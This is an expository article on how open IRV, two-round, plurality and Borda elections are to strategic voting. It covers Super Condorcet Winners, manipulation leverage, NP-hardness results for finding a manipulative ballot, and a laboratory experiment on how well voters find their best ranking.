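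He used a model called the *Perturbed Culture*, in which each voter independently has a probability θ of ranking candidate 1 first, candidate 2 second and so on. Otherwise, the voter's ranking is random. When θ is 0, every ranking is random, and when it is 1, all voters agree. Baltz's lopsided elections correspond to a θ of 0.5.

In a large electorate with *m* candidates, candidate 1 has a share of about θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of the first places. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer any given rival to him, which is (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. Under plurality, they can elect the rival by all voting for him if

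(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*, which simplifies to θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2).

The two-round system makes this harder, because the group has to put two candidates instead of one ahead of candidate 1 in the first round. It can do this only if θ < (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3).

Durand showed that these values are sharp thresholds. As the electorate grows, the probability that a group could change the winner rises towards 100% if θ is below the threshold and falls towards zero if it is above. For IRV, the threshold is zero for any number of candidates.

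| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 23.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.9% | 0 |
| Very many | 33.3% | 20.0% | 0 |

With five candidates and a θ of 5%, candidate 1 has 24% of the first places and the others have 19% each. Since 47.5% of voters prefer any given rival to candidate 1, under plurality they can easily elect that rival by all voting for him.

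Under the two-round system, the group's candidate and a third candidate each need more than 24% of the vote. The third candidate already has 9.5% from voters outside the group, so the group has to supply 24 points for its own candidate and 14.5 for the third, or 38.5 in all. It has enough voters to do this.

Under IRV, the group has to get candidate 1 eliminated in some round, but he can't be last in any round because his share is always above the average. He has 24% when five candidates remain (the average is 20%), 28.75% when four remain (25%), 36.7% when three remain (33.3%), and 52.5% when two remain (50%).

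### Super Condorcet Winners

Durand calls a candidate with this advantage a *Super Condorcet Winner*. In every group of k candidates that includes him, where k is two or more, more than 1/k of voters rank him above all the others in the group. For groups of two, this means he is the Condorcet winner. With three candidates, he must also have more than a third of the first-place votes. There are seven groups to check with four candidates and 15 with five.

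A Super Condorcet Winner always wins a sincere IRV count, because he is above average in every round. The proof that no group can stop him is short:

1. Suppose a group prefers D to the Super Condorcet Winner, W, and changes its ballots so that D wins.
2. W must then go out in some round, and D must still be in the race at that point.
3. Everyone in the group ranks D above W, so none of their sincere ballots would have counted for W in that round.
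4. All the ballots that would have counted for W there belong to voters outside the group, who haven't changed them. W therefore has at least as many votes as he would have had against the same opponents on sincere ballots.
5. That total is above average, so W can't be last, and he can't go out.

The definition has to cover every set of opponents because the group may be able to control the order in which the others are eliminated.

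In the second example electorate, A meets all three requirements. He has 41 of the 100 first places, and he beats B 53 to 47 and C 80 to 20. Whatever B's and C's supporters do, A keeps his 41 votes in the first round. The other two have only 59 between them, so at least one must finish below A. A wins if he then faces either of them in the final.

Insincere voting can defeat a Condorcet winner under IRV, even one who would win if everyone voted sincerely. Suppose 32 voters rank A-B-C, 37 rank B-A-C and 31 rank C-A-B. A beats B 63 to 37 and C 69 to 31, and also wins under IRV, but has slightly less than a third of the first-place votes. If two of B's supporters rank C first, the first-place totals become A 32, B 35 and C 33. A is eliminated, and B beats C 67 to 33.

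Durand looked for Super Condorcet Winners in two collections of real rankings, one from Netflix data and the other from FairVote's election data. He made several slightly altered copies of each original set of rankings and tested those.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original sets of rankings | 2,243 | 162 |
| Sets tested | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.3% | 99.98% |
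| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| IRV not open to any group | 95.9% | 96.3% |

In both collections, nearly all the elections in which no group could have changed the IRV result had a Super Condorcet Winner. The FairVote figures cover only 162 elections, though, so 3.7% is six elections. Alaska's special election in August 2022 had no Super Condorcet Winner. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but only 28.5% of voters ranked him first.

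### When voters have nothing in common

Durand's threshold of zero leaves open what happens at θ = 0 itself, when every voter's ranking is random. de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, worked out the answer for very large electorates:

| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 17% | 17% |
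| 4 | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The figures measure how often a group could change the winner. Earlier researchers had shown that the figure is 100% for plurality, the Borda count and minimax, even with three candidates. The figure is lower for IRV, but the difference shrinks with each extra candidate and eventually disappears.

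They also proved that in these electorates, a group of voters can change the IRV result by voting insincerely in practically every case where there is no Super Condorcet Winner. Suppose the IRV winner would have a below-average number of first places if only the winner and a certain set of opponents remained. Some members of the group change a few first places so that every candidate outside that set, other than the winner, is eliminated first. Others even out the votes of the opponents in the set until each has more than the winner, who is then eliminated. The opponents have enough votes for this because the winner is below average. Every ranking is about equally common, so the group can find members willing to make each change.

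Real voters are never this divided, and even slight agreement matters in a large electorate. Suppose there are three candidates, 2% of voters share a ranking that puts Candidate 1 first, and the rest rank the candidates at random. Candidate 1 can expect 51% of the vote in each head-to-head contest. With 100,000 voters, the standard deviation of his share is about 0.16 points, so he is almost certain to win both contests and to have more than a third of the first places. With 1,000 voters, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, and he loses each contest about a quarter of the time. IRV's resistance to insincere voting is therefore less reliable in a club or a small town, and least reliable when there are also many candidates.

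### Do groups really behave this way?

De Panafieu and colleagues interpret these counts as a record of regret after the vote, not as a forecast of what voters will do. They accept that thousands of voters often can't coordinate. The counts show how often some of the people who voted sincerely could have elected someone they liked better by voting differently together. In Alaska, some of Palin's supporters could have done this, whether or not any of them realized it.

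That is a sensible answer, but Eggers and Nowacki's measure is more useful to a voter choosing a ballot before the election because it accounts for her uncertainty.

The counts also give every successful group the same weight. In the second electorate, plurality and minimax both count as open to manipulation, although three C-B-A voters can elect B under plurality, while electing him under minimax takes 34 of his 39 supporters. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest refining the measure to account for the size of the group, the risk that its plan backfires, or how easily other voters could block it. They expect methods with more opportunities for strategic voting to see more of it, other things being equal, but they did not test this.

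When the number of possible manipulators is fixed, the probability that they could change the winner falls as the electorate grows. In work that de Panafieu and colleagues cite, Lirong Xia found that it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so the same group has about half the chance in an electorate four times as large.

Durand acknowledges another objection, that the random models are too simple. He compares the Perturbed Culture to the Ising model in physics, which has unrealistic details but explains how magnets lose their magnetism. His early calculations with a different model of opinion gave the same result for IRV. The German surveys and the FairVote ballots are better evidence because their basic preferences don't come from a random model.

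Ballots may already reflect strategic voting. If nine of A's supporters in the first electorate rank B first, B has 34 first places and beats A 74 to 26 and C 60 to 40. B is then a Super Condorcet Winner on those ballots, and a researcher would conclude that no group could have changed the result. Surveys avoid this problem because respondents have no obvious reason to lie when they rate politicians.

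### How many honest votes a lie is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) asked how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as she could by lying. A method's *manipulation leverage* is the smallest number that is enough in every possible election. This approach requires no model of the electorate and no values for the candidates.

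One of their examples has four candidates. With 101 voters, the ballots are:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C-D |
| 1 | D-A-B-C |
| 25 | B-C-D-A |
| 25 | C-D-A-B |
| 49 | D-C-B-A |

D wins under both IRV and the Borda count. The single A-B-C-D voter likes D least. If she submits C-A-B-D instead, C wins under both methods, by 51 votes to 50 in the IRV final and by 226 points to 225 under Borda.

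Under Borda, two more honest A-B-C-D ballots would also have elected C, because each gives C a point and D none. Under IRV, D would still have won with 23 more honest ballots, because they would have transferred from A to B and helped B outlast C. Starting at 25 extra ballots, the result depends on how officials break a tie between B and C. The voter can't be sure of a result as good as the one her lie produced until 100 extra ballots give A a majority.

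The leverage of the Borda count is always *m* − 2, where *m* is the number of candidates. Suppose a voter can elect C by lying. Her honest ballot would put C at least one point ahead of every candidate she likes less, and no ballot can put him more than *m* − 1 points ahead of anyone. Lying therefore gains C at most *m* − 2 points on any of those candidates. Each extra honest ballot gains him at least one, so *m* − 2 extra honest ballots would elect C or someone she likes better.

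With five candidates and 100,000 voters, the figures are very far apart:

| Method | Extra honest ballots needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Borda | 3 |
| Plurality | 50,000 |
| Minimax | about 75,000 |
| IRV and two-round | 99,999 |

Berker and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on Borda's figure for every size of electorate if it treats all voters alike and allows any candidate to win. This adds a number to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows only that insincere voting must sometimes benefit a voter.

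Their ranking is almost the reverse of the one from the German surveys, in which a group could gain under Borda in 37.7% of elections and under IRV in 2.0%. Both rankings can be right, because an insincere ballot under Borda moves only a few points, so it is often useful but never worth many votes. Under IRV, an insincere ballot usually does nothing, but it can occasionally change who is eliminated early and therefore the rest of the count.

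Leverage measures only the worst election for each method, however rare, not how often a voter will face one like it. In the IRV example, the other 100 ballots leave B and C tied at 25 votes when A is eliminated, and C and D tied at 50 in the final round. The voter's insincere ballot works because it breaks both ties, and no poll could have detected either one.

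## How hard the best ranking is to compute

The voter who broke two ties with one insincere ballot had four candidates to rank. If she had seen the other 100 ballots, she could have checked all 12 sensible instant-runoff voting (IRV) rankings by hand. With 13 candidates, as in the Republican primary poll, there are more than three billion sensible rankings. Computer scientists have asked whether there is a much faster way to find the best ranking than trying them all, and the answer depends on the counting rule.

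Researchers usually study whether, given every other ballot and a candidate X, some ranking makes X win. A voter who can answer this can find her optimal ballot by checking her favorite, then her second choice, and so on, until she finds a ranking that makes one of them win. How strongly she prefers one candidate to another doesn't matter here, because she knows exactly what result each ranking would produce.

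### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method can be fast in this sense even if doubling the number of candidates multiplies the work by a hundred. Trying every ranking is not fast. Going from 10 candidates to 20 multiplies the number of rankings by 670 billion.

P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers can be checked quickly. The voter's question is in NP because checking a ranking takes one count. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with access to the data can check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list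 that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

That problem is *NP-complete*, as are tens of thousands of others. Each of them is in NP, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as these, even if its answers are not quick to check. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers show how to translate every instance of a known NP-complete problem into an instance of the new one.

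If finding a voter's best ranking is NP-hard under some voting method, then no fast procedure can find it for every set of ballots unless P = NP. It could still be easy to find for most sets of ballots.

### Under Borda, fill the ballot one place at a time

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick started this line of research with *The computational difficulty of manipulating an election* (1989). They found a fast method for several common voting rules. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes how it works. A voter who wants X to win ranks X first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate who can go there without making X lose. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ranking elects X.

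Suppose four people have voted in a Borda count with four candidates. Two submitted C-B-D-A, one B-C-D-A and one D-A-C-B, which gives C 9 points, B 7, D 6 and A 2. A fifth voter's true order is A-B-C-D. If she votes sincerely, C wins with 10 points to B's 9.

The voter tries A first. Even with her three points, A has only 5 and C already has 9, so A cannot win. Then she tries B, who would have 10 points if she ranked him first. She wants him to win without a tie.

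| Place (points) | Candidate tried | Total if placed there | B still wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2) | A | 4 | Yes |
| Third (1) | C | 10 | No, a tie |
| Third (1) | D | 7 | Yes |
| Fourth (0) | C | 9 | Yes |

The ballot B-A-D-C elects B. It combines compromising with burying, and she needed both, because A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D each leave B and C tied.

The method never has to go back and change an earlier choice. Suppose it has put A second, but there is a winning ballot with A lower down. If A moves up to second place on that ballot, the candidates it passes each drop a place and lose a point, A gets no more points than the check already allowed, and B's total stays the same. The ballot still elects B, so putting A second didn't rule out a win for B.

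Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that the method works for any rule that elects the highest-scoring candidate, provided that a candidate's score depends only on which candidates each voter ranks below him and never falls when a voter ranks additional candidates below him. Plurality, Borda and minimax all qualify. (Minimax scores each candidate by the size of his worst defeat, and smaller defeats score higher.) With 13 candidates, the method needs at most 78 checks for each X.

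### Under IRV, the first step can already be wrong

In an IRV election, four voters rank the candidates A-B-C, three rank them B-A-C and three C-B-A. Officials settle ties in favor of the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically. An eleventh voter wants A to win.

If the voter ranks A first, B and C tie for last with three votes each, and C is eliminated. C's ballots go to B, who beats A 6 to 5. The greedy method stops here and returns the answer that no ranking elects A. But A wins if she submits C-A-B. The first count is then A 4, B 3, C 4, so B is eliminated, and A beats C 7 to 4.

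The method fails because it assumes that moving a candidate up can only help him, which isn't true under IRV. The voter can't fix this by trying other candidates in first place and then filling in the rest as before. Under Borda, she can judge each place on the ballot separately because it adds a known number of points to one candidate, but under IRV, her first choice may matter only because of its effect four rounds later, when her ballot counts for someone else.

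The difficulty of computing the best vote depends heavily on the number of rounds. It is easy in a two-round runoff, because a voter with one vote in the first round has only as many options as there are candidates. The Borda count is also easy to manipulate, but according to research that Holliday and colleagues cite, the Nanson method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate.

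### How an election can encode a puzzle

Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that under the single transferable vote it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter who knows all the other ballots can cast one that elects a given candidate. This holds even with one seat to fill, the case known as instant-runoff voting (IRV). They proved it by translating the exact cover problem into an election.

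The puzzle consists of a collection of items and some sets of three items each. The task is to choose sets so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen set. With six items and the sets {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6}, the only solution is {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. This example has only six pairs of sets to try, but with 90 items and 100 sets, there are about 3 × 10^25 ways to choose the 30 sets needed.

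In the election, the voter wants to elect C, and the main obstacle is a candidate W. Each item in the puzzle is also a candidate, and one more candidate, whom we can call the counter, keeps track of how many sets she has turned down. For the small puzzle above, their first places compare like this, with *N* standing for some large number:

| Candidate | Votes | Where the ballots go next |
|---|---|---|
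| C | *N* | |
| W | *N* − 1 | C |
| Each of the six items | *N* − 2 | W |
| The counter | *N* − 4 | W |

Each set also has several minor candidates with fewer votes than any of these, including a pair tied for last place. The voter's ballot breaks the tie by saving one of the two. Saving one leads to transfers that give two extra votes to each of the three items in that set, while saving the other gives two extra votes to the counter instead. Both members of the pair are soon eliminated, and her ballot passes to whichever member of the next pair she ranked higher. Her ranking is therefore a list of decisions to accept or reject each set.

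Suppose she accepts {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} and rejects the other two sets. All six items and the counter rise to *N* votes. W is last with *N* − 1 votes and goes out, W's ballots go to C, and C wins. If she accepts {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} instead, items 5 and 6 still have *N* − 2 votes. They go out before W, their ballots go to W, and C can no longer win. Accepting three sets doesn't help, because the counter then falls short.

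So C can win if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding the best IRV ballot could therefore be used to solve every exact cover puzzle quickly, and so every problem in NP. The construction needs several candidates for each set, so even this tiny puzzle becomes an election with more than 20 candidates. It also needs a long series of exact ties, all of which the voter has to know about.

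### Groups of voters

Walsh (2009) points out in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* that for most other voting rules, finding the best ranking is NP-hard only if votes carry different weights or the voter is unsure how others will vote. Weighted votes are common in shareholder meetings, and they can make the problem hard for a group even with only three candidates.

Suppose 139 votes are already in, 40 for A-B-C, 59 for B-C-A and 40 for C-A-B. Five shareholders with 40 votes between them want C to win, each must cast all her votes for one ranking, and ties go to B. If they all rank C first, A is eliminated and B beats C 99 to 80. To elect C, they have to eliminate B first, so A and C each need at least 60 first-choice votes. The five must therefore split their 40 votes exactly in half, with 20 ranking A first and 20 ranking C first.

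A group whose members hold 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5 votes can split into equal halves, since 11 and 9 make 20. If the members hold 13, 9, 8, 6 and 4 votes, they can't, because no combination that includes the 13 adds up to 20. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits into equal halves is NP-complete. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang showed in *When are elections with few candidates hard to manipulate?* (2007) that deciding whether a group with weighted votes can elect its candidate is also NP-complete under IRV, the two-round runoff and Borda with three candidates, and under minimax with four. Under plurality the problem is easy, because the group just votes for its candidate.

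This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a computer can list all the totals a group could reach by adding one shareholder at a time. With ten million votes and 100 shareholders, that takes about a billion simple steps. The problem becomes hard only if the weights have very many digits.

When every vote counts equally and there are few candidates, a group can easily compute its best rankings, because only the number of members who submit each ranking matters. A group of 1,000 can divide itself among the three sensible IRV rankings of three candidates in 501,501 ways, and a computer can check them all.

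Under Borda, finding the best rankings can be hard for two voters with equal votes, though it is never hard for one. Suppose two voters both rank X first in a field of five, and the four rivals can take at most 4, 4, 2 and 2 more points without catching up with X. Each voter has 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to give them. The greedy approach gives the most points to the rivals with the most room, so the first voter gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which leaves room for 1, 2, 1 and 2. No rival can then take the second voter's 3 points. But the two could have given 3, 1, 2, 0 and 1, 3, 0, 2, which add up to exactly 4, 4, 2 and 2.

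In 2011, Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, and separately Davies, Katsirelos, Narodytska and Walsh, proved that the two-voter Borda problem is NP-hard. In 2009, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had shown that a greedy method needs at most one voter more than the smallest group that could succeed. In the example, the method works with a third voter. The hardness of the Borda problem therefore protects an election only against a group that is exactly large enough.

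### P versus NP in December 2026

All these hardness results depend on P and NP being different, which is still an open question. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, but Fortnow, who believes P and NP are different, wrote on 3 December that he doesn't expect to see a proof either way in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Two other recent theorems are similar enough to cause confusion. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that testing whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true (a problem called 3-SAT) takes time that multiplies by some fixed factor with every added variable. The new algorithm is faster than that, but as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, it doesn't speed up NP problems in general.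 For instance, it doesn't speed up subset sum, the family of problems that the five shareholders have to solve.

The algorithm has no practical use for voters either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that it is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that would fit in a computer's memory. The result does undercut claims that relied on the hypothesis to show exactly how slow a procedure must be, but it doesn't affect NP-completeness proofs like Bartholdi and Orlin's.

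Then in November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof doesn't show that P ≠ NP, because ordinary computation could be much more powerful than algebraic computation.

Fortnow also notes that the formal question and the practical one could have different answers. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P and NP might differ while existing programs work well on the cases people care about. The second possibility looks close to the truth for elections.

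### How much work the search really takes

With five candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots has 60 sensible IRV rankings to try, and a computer can try them all instantly. Limiting how many candidates voters can rank can also keep the number down. New York's limit is five, so even with 13 candidates there are only 154,440 ways to fill a ballot completely.

She doesn't have to try every ranking when there are more candidates, either. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang gave a quicker method that follows the count round by round. In each round, one candidate would be eliminated without her vote, and her only useful options are to let him go out or, if one vote is enough, to save him.

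If the voter lets the candidate facing elimination go, she can wait to decide whom her ballot supports until she wants to save someone, because an extra vote for a candidate who would survive anyway changes nothing. If she saves him, her ballot stays with him until he is eliminated, and she has no choices to make until then.

In the ten-ballot example, C would be eliminated first without her vote. If she lets that happen, B leads A 6 to 4, and her one vote can't make A win. If she keeps C in, B is eliminated, her ballot stays with C, and A wins 7 to 4. She can't bring about any other result.

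In general, if the voter lets a candidate go out, the count continues with one candidate fewer. If she saves him, at least two candidates go out before she can choose again, first somebody else and later him. The number of routes with *m* candidates is therefore at most the number with *m* − 1 plus the number with *m* − 2. The Fibonacci numbers follow this rule and grow by a factor of about 1.62 at each step, so the running time is proportional to the number of ballots times 1.62^*m*.

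| Candidates | Sensible rankings | Routes to check, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,814,400 | 89 |
| 13 | 3,113,510,400 | 377 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 10,946 |
| 50 | 1.5 × 10^64 | 20,365,011,074 |

The number of routes still grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem, but slowly enough that the best ranking is easy to compute in any real election for a single office.

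Even these figures assume that she could save the trailing candidate at every opportunity, but one vote is rarely enough to do so. If each round independently had a 1% chance of being that close, a count with 100 candidates would have fewer than three routes on average.

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested how hard manipulation is to compute in practice on several kinds of election, including random ones and ones with real votes. In almost every case, it was easy to find a ranking that let a single voter manipulate the result or to prove that none existed. He chose single transferable voting because it was among the first methods proved NP-hard to manipulate and seemed one of the harder ones. His 2009 paper left open whether the problem is hard in practice for groups of voters.

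### Could another rule be hard in most cases?

Another voting rule might protect against strategic voting better than IRV does, by making the best ranking hard to find in nearly every election, not just in contrived ones. A series of theorems limits how far this approach can go.

In *Elections Can be Manipulated Often* (2008), Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan studied a randomly chosen voter who tries a random ranking. They assumed three candidates, voters whose rankings are all random, and a rule that treats the candidates alike. If the rule is far from being a dictatorship, the random ranking gets the voter a better result with a probability of at least some constant divided by the number of voters. She can run the count to check whether it worked, and try another ranking if it didn't.

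Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended this to four or more candidates in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2010), and Mossel and Rácz removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2012). These theorems strengthen the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by guaranteeing that voters can manipulate a minimum share of all sets of ballots, rather than at least one. The guarantee covers any rule that is far from every rule nobody can manipulate, so making such a rule more complicated can't hide every opportunity to manipulate it.

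The guaranteed share is extremely small, though. For *q* candidates and *n* voters, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved that the share is at least ε² / (10,000 × *n*³ × *q*³⁰), where ε is the proportion of ballot sets on which the rule differs from the nearest dictatorship. With four candidates and 100 voters, this lower bound is less than 10^−28. The true share is surely much larger for ordinary rules, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

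The random rankings are a bigger limitation, since real voters are never that divided. These theorems are good evidence against relying on complexity as a safeguard, but the simulations and survey data are much stronger evidence about how often a real voter could gain.

### From 1,186 days to 21 seconds

A campaign's calculation is harder than a voter's because a campaign can add thousands of ballots with any rankings it likes. Deshpande and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of changed ballots that would alter an IRV result is NP-complete. For a fixed order of elimination, their method, described in the section on campaigns, quickly finds the plan that needs the fewest ballots, but there can be many possible orders.

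In a field of 13, the 12 candidates behind the first-place finisher can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. The framework also covers elections with several seats, so it allows each round except the last to end with a candidate either winning or being eliminated. This multiplies the total by 2^12, to almost two trillion combinations. A search without shortcuts would take an estimated 1,186 days on the Republican poll.

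They shortened it by finding candidates who can't affect the result, however the campaign uses its budget of new ballots. For example, in Multnomah County's 2026 count, Sharon Meieran was third with 44,860 first-place votes, and all the write-ins together had 591. If a campaign could add at most 40,000 ballots and gave them all to one write-in candidate, who also picked up every other write-in vote, he would have 40,591 and still be eliminated before Meieran. A search can therefore remove the write-ins at the start and transfer their ballots without changing its answer.

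In the Republican poll, this kind of reasoning removed at least seven of the 13 candidates for reasonable budgets. With six left, the same formula gives 3,840 combinations. Deshpande and colleagues also excluded round-by-round patterns that the ballots made impossible, and the search took 21 seconds on a laptop.

Removing candidates this way is safer than ignoring everyone below a fixed percentage, as one earlier program for analyzing IRV counts did with candidates under 5%. Helping a minor candidate survive a round can change who is eliminated next, so a cutoff that doesn't account for the budget may discard the plan that works.

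How much the shortcut helps depends on the data. If all 13 candidates had been nearly level, or the campaign's budget had been very large, it would have removed none of them. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't improve the worst case, and couldn't, given the hardness results. But it made testing campaign plans against many resampled versions of the poll practical.

### When the voter doesn't know the other ballots

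Everything so far assumes that the voter has seen all the other ballots. As Holliday and colleagues put it, she could then simply compute which ranking is best. With only a poll, she has to find the ranking with the highest expected benefit over all the ballots that others might cast. Following the count is no longer enough, because she might be able to elect A in one possible election by ranking C first and in another by ranking B first, but she can cast only one ballot.

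One way to compute the best ranking is to add up the possibilities with Baltz's formula. With ten candidates, the sum for the first place on the voter's ballot has two parts, which cover 362,880 and 3,628,800 orders of elimination, though most of them have almost no chance of happening.

The alternative is to simulate the election, trying every sensible ranking on a million random draws of the other ballots. With five candidates, this takes 60 million counts, or about a minute for a program that runs a million counts per second. With ten candidates, it takes 1.8 trillion counts, or three weeks.

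But her ballot makes no difference in most draws, and the route method can find the exceptions with little computation. If she could change the winner in one draw out of a thousand, only 1,000 draws need the full comparison, which takes about half an hour instead of three weeks. Those 1,000 draws are enough to tell a good ranking from a bad one, but not to tell which of two nearly equal rankings is better.

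Holliday and colleagues doubted that a voter who has only a summary, such as the head-to-head margins, could always sample enough elections, because she would have to find complete sets of ballots that match the summary. So they used neural networks instead.

In a race with five candidates, a voter can easily compute her best ranking, but she may not have an accurate enough poll to base it on. A polling error of one percentage point can change which ballot comes out best, and she can't detect such an error by computing more.

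## Whether voters find the best ranking in practice

When a voter in a real election submits a poor ranking, it is hard to tell whether the polls misled her or she had good information and reasoned badly from it. Dellis and Kröger removed the first possibility in a laboratory experiment by showing each participant every other ballot before she voted, so she only had to work out which ranking was best.

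### Three computer ballots and one person

Each of the 104 participants, in Quebec City and Montreal, voted in a group of four, with a computer casting the other three ballots. A participant earned $40 if A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and, when there was a fourth candidate, $10 for D. Her true order was therefore always A-B-C-D, and she had to rank every candidate. At the end, the experimenters drew one election at random and paid her what she had earned in it.

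Each participant faced six sets of computer ballots under instant-runoff voting (IRV) and the same six under the Borda count. She voted on each set twice in a row and saw the result each time, for 24 votes in all. Before voting under each rule, she had to answer every question in a comprehension test correctly, so simple confusion about the count can't explain the results.

The table shows what participants did under IRV the first time they saw each set.

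| Other three ballots | Best IRV ranking | Cast a best ranking | Voted sincerely | Swapped A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA, CAB, CBA | B first | 49% | 18% | 39% |
| BCDA, DBAC, DACB | B first | 63% | 10% | 46% |
| DBCA, CBAD, CABD | B first, C above D | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| BAC, BAC, CAB | A-B-C (sincere) | 25% | 25% | 57% |
| BADC, CDAB, DBAC | A first, B second | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | A-B-C (sincere) | 22% | 22% | 36% |

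In the fourth row, if a participant ranks B first, B gets three of the four first-place votes and wins. If she votes sincerely, A and C tie for last place, and a random draw eliminates one of them. B wins if A is eliminated, but if C is eliminated, A and B tie in the final round and another draw decides the winner. The sincere ballot therefore gives A a one-in-four chance and otherwise elects B, so it can't do worse than the swap, but 57% of participants swapped. Risk aversion can't explain this, because both ballots guarantee at least $30.

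In the last two rows, swapping A and B gives up A's chance of winning without making the worst result any less likely. On average, 43% of participants swapped in the three situations where swapping could only lose them money, and 34% did in the three where the swapped ballot was one of the best.

Across all six situations, 35% of first-try IRV ballots were optimal, compared with 49% under Borda. Random rankings would have been optimal about 19% of the time under IRV and 12% under Borda. Dellis and Kröger also checked how often participants cast the same ballots when they were *not* optimal. Under Borda this happened 20% of the time, so people were clearly choosing them deliberately. Under IRV it happened 34% of the time, almost as often as when they were optimal.

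Here is how all the ballots divide up, counting both tries and putting each ballot in only one category:

| Ballot | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (sincere or not) | 37% | 51% |
| Sincere but not optimal | 8% | 9% |
| A and B swapped, not optimal | 20% | 10% |
| Copied the computer voters' preferences | 13% | 16% |
| Anything else | 22% | 14% |

Counting the sincere ballots that were also optimal, about a fifth of the IRV ballots were sincere, hardly more than under Borda.

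Dellis and Kröger see the swap as a rule of thumb that people adopt when the count is too complicated to work through. They point out that it resembles sensible behavior under plurality, where a voter whose favorite is trailing should vote for her second choice. Plurality habits may explain most of the swapping. Canadians elect their parliament by plurality, and anyone with those habits would have thought A had no chance in any of the six situations, since none of the computer voters ever ranked A first. An experiment in which A sometimes started with a few first places would show whether people swap out of habit or because A looks weak.

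### What the mistakes cost

Participants earned $23.21 per election under IRV and $28.33 under Borda on their first tries, averaging over the random draws that break ties. This looks like a heavy price for complexity, but the six situations were worth less under IRV to begin with. The winning probabilities that Dellis and Kröger publish for every possible ballot let us work out what other voters would have earned:

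| Voter | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Always casts an optimal ballot | $25.94 | $34.17 |
| Always swaps A and B | $24.58 | $28.33 |
| Always votes sincerely | $24.27 | $28.33 |
| The participants | $23.21 | $28.33 |
| Ranks at random | $21.31 | $22.44 |

Participants earned $5.12 less under IRV than under Borda, but a perfect strategist would also have earned less under IRV, by $8.23. Participants achieved 41% of the possible gain over random ranking under IRV and 50% under Borda, so they did worse at IRV, but by less than the earnings suggest. In Dellis and Kröger's statistical model, which controls for how much each ballot was worth, the share of optimal ballots is still 11 percentage points lower under IRV.

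The participants would have earned more under IRV by ignoring the other ballots and always ranking sincerely. They would also have earned slightly more by submitting the ballots they had cast under Borda. That difference was 13 cents on the first try, which could easily be chance, and 34 cents on the second, which probably wasn't. The amounts are small, but they suggest that the participants' IRV ballots were poorly suited to the IRV count.

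Experience helped only slightly. When participants saw the same situation again, the share of optimal ballots rose from 35.4% to 38.8% under IRV and from 49.2% to 53.5% under Borda. The gains were similar in size, but only the Borda gain was statistically significant. Participants' difficulty was clearer from how often they changed their ballots, which was 47% of the time under IRV and 26% under Borda. Many gave up an optimal ballot. Of those who cast an optimal ballot the first time, 92% did so again under Borda but only 61% under IRV.

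Luck in the feedback probably explains much of this. Under IRV, even the optimal ballot led to a random draw in all six situations. In the last row of the first table, a participant who voted sincerely, as she should have, saw C win half the time and could easily have concluded that she had made a mistake. Under Borda, the optimal ballot produced a certain winner in five of the six situations. Draws like these are common with four voters and very rare in a city election, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether voters would learn over years of IRV elections.

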